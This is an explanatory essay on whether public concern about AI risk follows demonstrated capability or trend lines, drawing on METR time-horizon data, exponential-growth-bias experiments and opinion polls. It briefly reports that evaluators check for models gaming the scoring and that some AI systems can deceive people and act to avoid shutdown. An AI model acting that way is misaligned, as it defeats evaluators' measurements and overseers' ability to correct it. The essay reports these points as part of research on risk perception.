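# How public judgments of AI risk track demonstrated capability rather than trend lines

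## Two ways to judge the risk of a technology that is improving

People can judge the risk of artificial intelligence (AI) by what current systems visibly do or by where their measured improvement is heading. The two approaches give much the same answer for a technology that changes slowly, but they can give very different answers for one that doubles in ability every few months. This matters for governance because laws and international agreements take years to make. Some AI researchers and commentators believe that most people judge by what current systems do, and that public concern therefore lags behind the technology. Surveys and experiments can test this hypothesis.

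A garden pond shows the difference. Suppose duckweed covers a thousandth of the surface and doubles its area every week. The owner sees a small green patch and concludes that the fish are safe. A neighbour who has measured the patch for a month concludes that the weed will block the light before the summer ends. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives a rule of thumb for picturing such growth, which is that ten doublings make a quantity about a thousand times larger. The weed would therefore cover the pond in about ten weeks, though seven-eighths of the water would still be clear after seven. The neighbour could still be wrong, since a cold spell might stop the weed.

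The owner has made a level judgment, a judgment of risk based on what the thing can do now. In the case of AI its raw material is demonstrated capability, meaning what people have publicly seen a system do. The neighbour has made a trend judgment, based on a trend line, which is a series of past measurements extended into the future. In symbols, with R for perceived risk:

- Level judgment: R = f(C(t))
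- Trend judgment: R = f(C(t+h)), where C(t+h) = C(t) · 2^(h/d)

C(t) is capability today, h is how far ahead a person looks, d is the doubling time (the time a growing quantity takes to double), and f is the rule that person uses to turn capability into danger. When h is zero, the two judgments are the same. They are also nearly the same for someone who looks years ahead but expects hardly any growth, or who expects growth but badly underestimates how it compounds, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. If a poll asks only "how worried are you?", researchers can't tell these people apart from their answers. They also can't distinguish them from someone who accepts the whole projection but thinks a far more capable AI would be harmless, which is a disagreement about f.

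### The METR time horizon

Using the formula requires a way to measure C. The best-known candidate is the 50% time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit institute that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that on some days seemed to depend on the latest update to METR's graph.

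METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the institute posts its results, sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

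p(success) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^β)

Here L is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When L equals H, the formula gives a success rate of one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than H.

A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours. Its success also varies among tasks close to its horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on how long the work would take a person with the right skills but no knowledge of the project. METR therefore warns against reading an eight-hour horizon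 as the ability to do a professional's working day.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, counting from 2019. In January 2026 it repeated the estimate with a larger set of 228 tasks, and the result depended heavily on the starting date. The last two columns below show the formula applied to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR put at 320 minutes.

| Models counted from | Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 320-minute horizon one year later |
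| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

Two people who both judge by the trend in METR's data can thus make forecasts for next year that differ almost fivefold. Some of the speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 on was 165 days.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that few tasks remained that the best models could not do. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it also added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable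 with that set of tasks. The chart could still show that the level had risen, but no longer by how much. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* accordingly gives the model's result only as "at least 16 hours".

METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and finds continued exponential improvement on some capabilities. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information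 that put the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand, but the doubling time falls between those in the two faster rows of the table.

For the time horizon, the growth rate is in some respects more certain than the present level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that stretches every task by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Equal ratios of task length may also not represent equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation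 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The claim that people ignore the trend

Julian Schrittwieser gave the hypothesis its best-known form in a September 2025 essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He is a researcher at Anthropic and previously worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and MuZero at Google DeepMind. He wrote that people notice AI still makes mistakes when it writes programs or designs websites, and conclude too quickly that it will never do these things as well as a person. He compared this with the first weeks of Covid, when politicians and journalists kept treating a pandemic as remote even though case numbers were already growing exponentially.

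The conclusion Schrittwieser describes goes further than a level judgment. Someone who thinks "this system can't do my job" is judging C(t), while someone who thinks "no such system ever will" is making a forecast that assumes an infinite doubling time. The difference matters because someone who has made only the first judgment may change their mind as soon as they are asked about next year. Schrittwieser's data were also about AI, and he offered only an impression and an analogy for how the public reasons.

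Schrittwieser's forecast has held up so far. GetPodcast's *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, an interview with him about the essay, gives its implications as agents that can work a full day by 2026 and expert-level breadth by 2027. In February 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which meets the 2026 prediction if one ignores METR's caution about what a working day is.

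Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar complaint in the think tank's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026). He likens the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carried on as before. By 2026, he writes, most have left the beach, but many still expect to ride out the wave from a high-rise. He calls the habit of underestimating AI progress "exponential blindness". His example is a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who argued that METR's apparent exponential trend was really an S-curve about to flatten. On the day it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that continued the trend.

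Hammond counts this as a refutation. It is evidence against a plateau in early 2026, but a later one is still possible. METR points out that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

The title of Hammond's essay contrasts people who want to see effects before they believe in them with people who act on the trend line. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a case for the first approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which urges forecasters to become "AI empiricists" now that companies publish data on how AI performs in their own offices. Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each, so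 if AI's performance on real work improved at the same rate as on benchmarks, the extrapolators would be wrong about the date by less than two years. Naam's more damaging claim is that performance on real work improves much more slowly. How far anyone should trust the trend line depends on whether that is true.

### What a demonstration can show

A demonstration is any occasion when people see, use or hear about something a system has done. Some demonstrations show ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, mentions agents that wrote a C compiler or ported a large video game, jobs that would take a person working alone weeks or months. Others show failure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two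 that lead Epoch's own index of capabilities. Some demonstrations also show harm, which can come from ability, as when a criminal uses a cloned voice to empty a bank account, or from failure, as when an agent wipes a hospital's records by mistake.

Demonstrations of ability or harm should raise concern, if they change it at all, but the effect of a failure is harder to predict. When a chatbot invents a court case, one reader might decide that it is too weak to threaten anyone, while another, whose doctor has started using the same chatbot, might worry more than before. Both have made a level judgment, but they have different dangers in mind. A takeover or a cyberattack requires a strong system, while an accident requires only a weak one used for important work.

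If an AI system's failure makes half of a study's participants more concerned and the other half less concerned by the same amount, average concern doesn't change, and the researcher may report that the failure had no effect even though it affected everyone. Questions about particular dangers would reveal these changes, which a single question about AI risk in general would miss.

### What the claim predicts

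If people judge risk by a technology's current capability, a forecast should change their opinions little, even when they understand it and have no special reason to doubt its source. Seeing a capable system should change their opinions more. Comparing the two effects is fair only if the forecast and the demonstration are otherwise alike, and they seldom are. A forecast is usually presented as a number, while a demonstration is vivid and may be something people tried themselves.

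The claim also implies that people will be surprised in one direction, by AI that is more capable than they expected. Somebody who tried a chatbot a year ago and assumes nothing has changed underestimates current capability by a factor of 2^(h/d), which is about seven at a doubling time of 131 days. People who extrapolate with the right doubling time should overestimate about as often as they underestimate.

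This prediction needs careful handling because forecasters who use the trend can also underestimate AI. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, started from a horizon of about five hours and used the trend to calculate slightly under 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her median guess to 24 in case the recent faster pace was real. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in March she expected more than 100 hours by December. She had accounted for growth but underestimated AI because of the d she chose. The work week reported in November, if it means 40 hours, is well above her January median and well below her March guess, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

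Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was surprised in the opposite direction, by slower progress. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Repeated surprise that AI capabilities exceed expectations is therefore weak evidence that people are judging by current capability, unless we also know what rate of growth they had assumed.

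Several other explanations would produce much the same pattern. People may take their views on AI from politicians and other leaders they trust, who tend to speak up after something dramatic has happened. If so, opinion should split along party lines and move after a speech even when no new system has appeared. People may also discount forecasts because they distrust AI companies, which issue many of them and stand to gain from the excitement. A distrustful public should dismiss a projection from OpenAI but take the same projection seriously from a source with nothing to sell, whereas people who judge AI by its current capability should dismiss both.

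Worry about jobs is perhaps the hardest to separate, because it rises as systems become good enough to replace people. It therefore follows demonstrated capability almost by definition, whatever people think about trend lines. If worry about jobs explains the concern, a demonstration of AI programming should alarm programmers much more than nurses.

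## Judging AI by the mistakes people can see

A level judgment starts with what people think AI can do today. Nobody can test a system on everything, so people form an impression from a few encounters, such as a chatbot's answer to their own question or a colleague's story about a ridiculous answer. That impression can be out of date. It can also be wrong because one mistake, or one impressive answer, is weaker evidence of a system's other abilities than people think.

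### What people believe AI can do now

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, tested whether people know what machines have already done. On 19 September 2017, 213 Americans estimated the year in which computers or robots would do, or had already done, each of 12 tasks. They could also answer "never". Meikle judged that machines had clearly done four of the tasks.

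| Task | Year a machine did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Correctly identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

For each of these tasks, more than half of the participants gave a future date or said it would never happen. Another four tasks were debatable, such as translating or writing news articles so well that readers couldn't tell the result from human work. The median answers for these four ranged from 2025 to 2030, and 15% to 30% of participants wrote "never". Participants did distinguish these from tasks that were clearly out of reach in 2017, with 52% saying that no machine would ever write a blockbuster screenplay and 73% saying that none would ever found a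 religion.

This is thin evidence for a general claim about the public. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who earned 30 cents each. Only four tasks had a clear right answer, and machines had done all four within the previous two years or so, so anyone who had missed that news would get them wrong. Some of the dates are also open to argument. Meikle's main example of AI in cancer care is IBM's Watson matching doctors' choice of treatments, which isn't the same as identifying a type of cancer. People who underestimate what AI can do now also don't necessarily underestimate how fast it will improve. In Meikle's next study, laypeople expected human-level AI no later than experts did.

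By 2025 many Americans knew about AI's everyday abilities, but fewer knew about the alarming ones. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that AI systems can deceive people, and fewer still knew that systems can act to avoid being shut down. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes is unlikely to see either, so they could understand that product accurately and still underestimate the abilities most relevant to loss of control.

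### From one mistake to a general verdict

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran a classic experiment on how people react to a machine's errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, they asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and use business students' application files to forecast how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each compared with the truth. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

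Among participants who saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentile points on average and the participants missed by 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves. The pattern recurred in a task about airline passengers, where the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and again when the same team repeated that experiment with 1,036 people.

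Some of this loss of confidence was reasonable. The researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated, and a forecast that misses by 23 percentile points may be worse than people had imagined. The choice that followed is harder to defend. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and this group was still among the least likely to bet on it. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* attributes such reactions to a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines don't make errors. Someone with this expectation takes a single error as a sign that the machine is broken, but would put a person's error down to a bad day.

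*The guarded engagement loop*, a later paper on how people take up generative AI, describes reactions to algorithmic error as more variable than the early experiments implied, and suggests that they may depend on the task, the user's experience and how easy the output is to check. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

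Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so more errors reduced use, but not by much. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents an attempt, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25. The tool's value therefore fell by 20 cents between the one-error and five-error groups, while bids fell by only six. People who had seen a single error bid as though the tool would fail nearly half the time, which looks like algorithm aversion. However, they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill. There was also no group that saw no errors, so it's impossible to say how much the first error lowered bids.

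In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) tested how people generalize from a model's correct answer or error on one question to its performance on another. They asked people to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects as different as law and arithmetic.

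For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To learn when they did, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses and used it to predict revisions across 10,000 new pairs. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People seemed to generalize most from wrong answers to easy questions. Seeing a system answer a basic question about colour correctly is unlikely to change their minds about whether it can handle advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to.

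### Why silly mistakes count for so much

This way of reasoning works well for people. A teacher who sees a pupil get 7 + 5 wrong is right to expect that pupil to struggle with calculus. Suppose a good maths student fails a simple addition once in 100 tries and a weak student fails it 30 times. A failure is then 30 times as likely to come from the weak student. Now suppose the good student fails a hard problem half the time and the weak student fails it nine times in ten. A failure on that problem is less than twice as likely to come from the weak student, so a teacher learns little from it.

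Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it can fail. They gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to people. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but how hard a problem was for people had no bearing on whether ChatGPT solved it. Yet the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's performance expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, and they lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection". Their best-known example is that ChatGPT passed a business-school course but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", whereas a person who miscounted would be very unlikely to pass the course.

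They found the same thing outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, but the researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all these answers as equally useless, but some were misunderstandings a person might have and others were bizarre. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while advice on the best baby food would be strange. After the strange answers, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. In the following period, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively used the chatbot.

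The 2026 diagram experiment only partly supports this. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. Failures on simple diagrams did lower participants' stated expectations of AI in general by significantly more. Perhaps people will keep using a tool with strange-looking weaknesses if they can see what those weaknesses are, but still think less of it. Stated expectations are the more relevant measure for public opinion about AI, since most voters are not making bids.

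Projection makes people overestimate AI as well. When a system passes a hard exam, people assume it can do all the easier things that a person with that qualification could do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well people's expectations would match the models' answers. GPT-4, the most capable, came first when misplaced trust and misplaced distrust counted equally, but narrowly last when misplaced trust counted 99 times as much, because people who had seen it succeed expected too much of it. People also overestimate how closely an AI's choices will resemble human ones. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf,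 and their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Visible mistakes may make the public underestimate AI only for a time. Dreyfuss and Raux model what happens as the technology improves. People who expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI adopt it too late, because they give too much weight to its silly mistakes. They then use it for too much, including jobs that people still do better. If opinions about AI's power follow the same course, they should lag behind the trend for a while and then overshoot it. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was asked about danger.

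### Do mistakes make AI look weak or dangerous?

A chatbot's mistake, such as the invented court case, can reassure one person and alarm another. The experiments on errors measured only reliance on AI, so the evidence on fear has to come from the reasons people give in surveys.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the comments of 342 Americans who disagreed with it, about 31% of those asked. The most common objection, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said in one way or another that AI was not a threat yet.

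In several of the "not yet" comments, respondents argued from a failure they had seen. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably, and so felt that "we're not close to this". Another thought AI would probably never be in a position to cause an extinction directly, because of hallucinations (the confident false statements that chatbots produce). This is the jump from "not now" to "never" that Schrittwieser complained about. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people treated AI's present inability as reason enough not to worry now, with no argument about how soon it might change or how long preparations would take.

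These are almost purely level judgments, but there weren't many of them. A fifth of the people who disagreed is about 7% of everyone asked, and the category also includes forecasts, such as the view that AI won't threaten extinction within the next century. One respondent had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later we are still here. That respondent was extrapolating from the record of past warnings rather than the record of AI progress. The statement also names pandemics and nuclear war, which makes it easy for people to answer that those are worse.

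Failures make many people feel that AI is less safe in everyday use. The polling firm Civiqs found in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) that 65% of American adults don't trust AI to be safe, while 19% do. When it asked how AI is unsafe, the most common answer was misinformation, mistakes and false output, at 21%. "AI has given me incorrect information on several occasions," one respondent wrote. Only 8% mainly feared that AI would become autonomous.

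The public's worries about AI are mixed. In a rough regrouping of the Civiqs answers, 28% concern failures (mistakes and biased output), while 39% concern harms that require a system that works well (malicious use, deepfakes, lost jobs and autonomous AI). The line between the groups is blurry because the category for mistakes also includes people who worry that AI makes it easy to spread false information, a harm that doesn't require the AI to fail. Even so, some people treat hallucinations as a reason to call AI unsafe, and others treat them as a reason to dismiss the idea that it could wipe out humanity.

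We can't tell from either source which effect is larger. Civiqs asked people how AI is unsafe, so anyone reassured by AI's blunders had nowhere to say so. Rethink Priorities analysed only the comments of people who had rejected the statement, so it left out anyone whom the blunders had frightened into agreeing. People also don't always know why they believe something, and respondents in both surveys may have made up some of their reasons when asked.

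*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, covers an October 2025 survey that asked 2,519 American adults about both their experience of AI mistakes and the risk they think AI poses to society. Some 53.3% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 48.6% placed AI in the top two of five risk levels. But the report gives the two results separately, and from the totals alone, people in both groups could make up anywhere from 2% to 49% of the sample. The totals therefore don't show whether seeing mistakes frightens people, reassures them or does neither.

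In the Wisconsin survey, 40.3% of respondents put generative AI's risk to society in the top two levels, eight points fewer than for AI in general. If hallucinations were the main source of fear, one would expect generative AI, the kind that hallucinates, to be rated the greater risk. The comparison is weak, because the survey's description of AI in general mentioned self-driving cars, the military and law enforcement, which can kill or jail people.

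### People who know more about what AI can do

If people judge risk by current capability, those who know more about what AI can already do should worry more. The Bryson Gillette poll fits this prediction. The firm scored respondents on 16 questions about what AI can and can't do now, and divided them into high (24% of adults), moderate (61%) and low (15%) scorers. It then described two future technologies: "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed them.

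| Share of each group that | High | Moderate | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sees possible extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| wants expert-level AI never, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| expects that expert-level AI will be developed | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| sees curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

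High scorers were also more likely to support strong regulation. Low scorers wanted regulation too, but their first choice for who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI was technology companies.

The poll can't show that teaching people what AI can do would make them want to regulate it. Almost half of the high scorers were 55 or older, more than half had a college degree, and they had higher incomes. Any of these differences might affect both what people know and how cautious they are. People who are already worried might also read more about AI and so learn that it can deceive. In addition, respondents get credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so those inclined to believe bad things about AI are more likely to get those questions right.

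The last row of the table shows that high scorers were more impressed than low scorers by curing diseases as well as by the dangers. Low scorers may have had fewer opinions of any kind, so some of the difference in worry may reflect how much people had thought about the subject. This can't be the whole explanation, because high scorers weren't keener on every benefit. Ending disease, ageing and death with superhuman AI appealed to 55% of each group.

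Other measures of knowledge show the opposite pattern. Unrestricted development had the support of 46% of people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning. Among both daily users and low scorers, 39% supported it. Using AI every day, working on it and answering questions about it correctly are evidently different things, and people who earn their living from a technology have their own reasons to want it unrestricted.

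Even if knowledge does cause concern, high scorers may have been worried either by the AI systems they knew about or by the ones they expected. They knew more about what AI does today, but they were also much more likely to expect expert-level AI to arrive. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give randomly chosen people the correct answers about current AI and check whether their worry rises even when their forecasts stay the same.

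## Why people underestimate steady doubling

Someone who knows exactly what AI can do today still has to work out what it could do after a few years of steady doubling. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 2 hours, and the horizon doubles every six months. After three years it has doubled six times and reached 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. In experiments on how people estimate this kind of growth in money, pollution and epidemics, most people guess too low, often by a wide margin.

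### From pollution to bank deposits

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people fast-growing series, for example of pollution levels, and asked them to continue them by intuition. Nine in ten gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth (cited in Teichman and Zamir 2022).

When a series grows as e^(bx), people's guesses roughly follow e^(βbx), where β is the share of the exponent they take into account. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, β was typically below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect the 2-hour horizon to reach only 4.6 hours in three years.

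Psychologists agreed more about the error than about its cause. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, held that people recognize exponential growth but get its parameters wrong. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that they instead extend a polynomial, a curve that bends upwards but doesn't keep doubling. Telling people the correct doubling time might be enough to correct the error if Keren was right, but if Jones was, they would also have to learn a different kind of curve.

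The finding that people underestimate steady doubling doesn't depend on any single experiment. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), for example, found that most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line. However, a review written during the Covid pandemic judged one seminal early study, which researchers still cite widely, to be seriously flawed.

People can also extend a straight trend well. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue patterns of dots, and the participants' extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. This matters for the hypothesis that people ignore trend lines, because a person could take the trend in a chart of AI progress seriously and still forecast a level not far above today's.

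Meikle tested how the error depends on the speed of growth. Each of 455 Americans imagined putting $1 in a bank that paid one of six yearly rates, saw the first few balances, and, without a calculator or scratch paper, guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years.

| Yearly growth | Correct balance in year 20 | Guessed too low for year 20 | Guessed too low for year 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
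| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

At 10% a year, the share who guessed too low for year 20 was barely distinguishable from half. The median miss was $3.73, exactly the error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and answering $3. At 50%, the median miss was $3,285, so a typical guess must have been around $40.

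Total growth is a better guide than the yearly rate to how many people would underestimate AI progress. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, which lies between 10% growth for 40 years (a factor of 45) and 25% growth for 20 years (a factor of 87). About 79% of participants guessed too low in both of those cases, so if people treat AI's time horizon like a bank balance, roughly four in five would underestimate the 128 hours. METR's slowest estimate of AI progress, 3.6 times a year, is yearly growth of about 260%, but comparing AI with the fifth row on that basis would exaggerate the problem. Almost any sensible guess would be below $76 billion, and few people need a forecast of AI 20 years ahead.

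### A model with one parameter

Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, proposed a model that makes it possible to say how biased a person is. Imagine that each year's interest on a deposit goes into two places. A share α stays in the account and earns further interest, while the rest goes under the mattress and earns nothing. At a constant growth rate i per period, a person with accuracy α believes that after t periods the original quantity will have multiplied by:

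(1 + αi)^t + (1 − α)it

When α is 1, the second term disappears and the answer is correct, and when α is 0, the formula becomes the straight line 1 + it. In the AI example, i is 1 because the horizon grows by 100% each half-year, and t is the number of half-years. Over three years, a person with an α of 0.6 would expect the horizon to grow by a factor of 1.6^6 + 0.4 × 6, or about 19.2, which takes it from 2 hours to about 38 hours.

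| Time from now | Correct (α = 1) | α = 0.6 | α = 0 | Repeating the last gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 6.7 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 years | 32 hours | 16 hours | 10 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 years | 128 hours | 38 hours | 14 hours | 8 hours |

The last column describes a person who never hears about doubling. They see that the horizon rose from 1 hour to 2 over the past six months, so they add one hour for every six months ahead. They forecast less growth than someone with an α of 0, who at least understands that the next step is from 2 hours to 4.

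All three people, when given a growth rate, agree about the next six months because nothing has compounded yet. This is an advantage of the model over the 1975 formula, which has a biased person going wrong from the first step. Three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's participants answered one-period questions exactly right. The bias therefore poorly explains why anyone would be surprised by an AI model released one doubling later. It explains more when progress is faster. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days for models since 2024, or about four times a year. At that rate, someone with an α of 0.6 would expect only half the correct horizon after a year.

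Levy and Tasoff asked a representative sample of the US population ten questions about the value of investments and paid them for accuracy. Participants answered online and could use a calculator or ask a friend. About a third had an α of 0, meaning they treated compound growth as linear. The median was 0.6, and 96% were below 1, the value for someone who compounds correctly. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education, so neither experience nor schooling seems to reduce the bias.

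On questions about accounts with regular deposits, a third of the responses were lower than the sum of the deposits, so some of the low answers came from errors in addition, not just from underestimating compound interest. Estimates of α for individuals are also noisy.

The error does seem to matter outside experiments. Levy and Tasoff found that an α of 1 rather than 0 was associated with 55–90% more accumulated assets, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Stango and Zinman had brought the bias into economics in 2009. In US household finance surveys from 1977 and 1983, they found that people who made larger errors on a question about interest rates saved less, owned fewer shares and had more short-term debt relative to their income. These are correlations, and people who have saved a lot may simply have had more practice with compound interest.

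Under the model, the wording of a forecast also matters. A horizon that doubles every six months quadruples every year and grows by about 41% every three months. Given these three descriptions of the same trend, a person with an α of 0.6 would forecast three-year horizons of 38, 51 and 33 hours respectively. Shorter periods mean more steps to compound, so the person misses more of the growth.

### Expecting progress to level off

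People may also forecast too little progress because they expect improvement to slow down, as it usually does when a person learns a skill. A beginner at darts improves quickly in the first few evenings and then more and more slowly. Psychologists call this curve exponential too, because the remaining room for improvement shrinks by a steady proportion, but it flattens over time, while the time horizon's curve gets steeper.

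*Thinking about doing* describes experiments on whether people know that performance improves quickly with practice and then levels off. The researchers invented a hand-eye coordination task called Lollitoss, confirmed that players' scores followed this pattern, and asked other people to predict the scores from one attempt to the next. These people predicted the pattern correctly but expected beginners to start out better than they did.

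If people apply the same curve to AI, a burst of progress would look to them like a sign that the fast part is nearly over. The analogy is doubtful because each point on METR's trend line is a new model, often with more computing power and better training methods, rather than the same learner at a later stage. Each model may level off while results keep improving from one model to the next.

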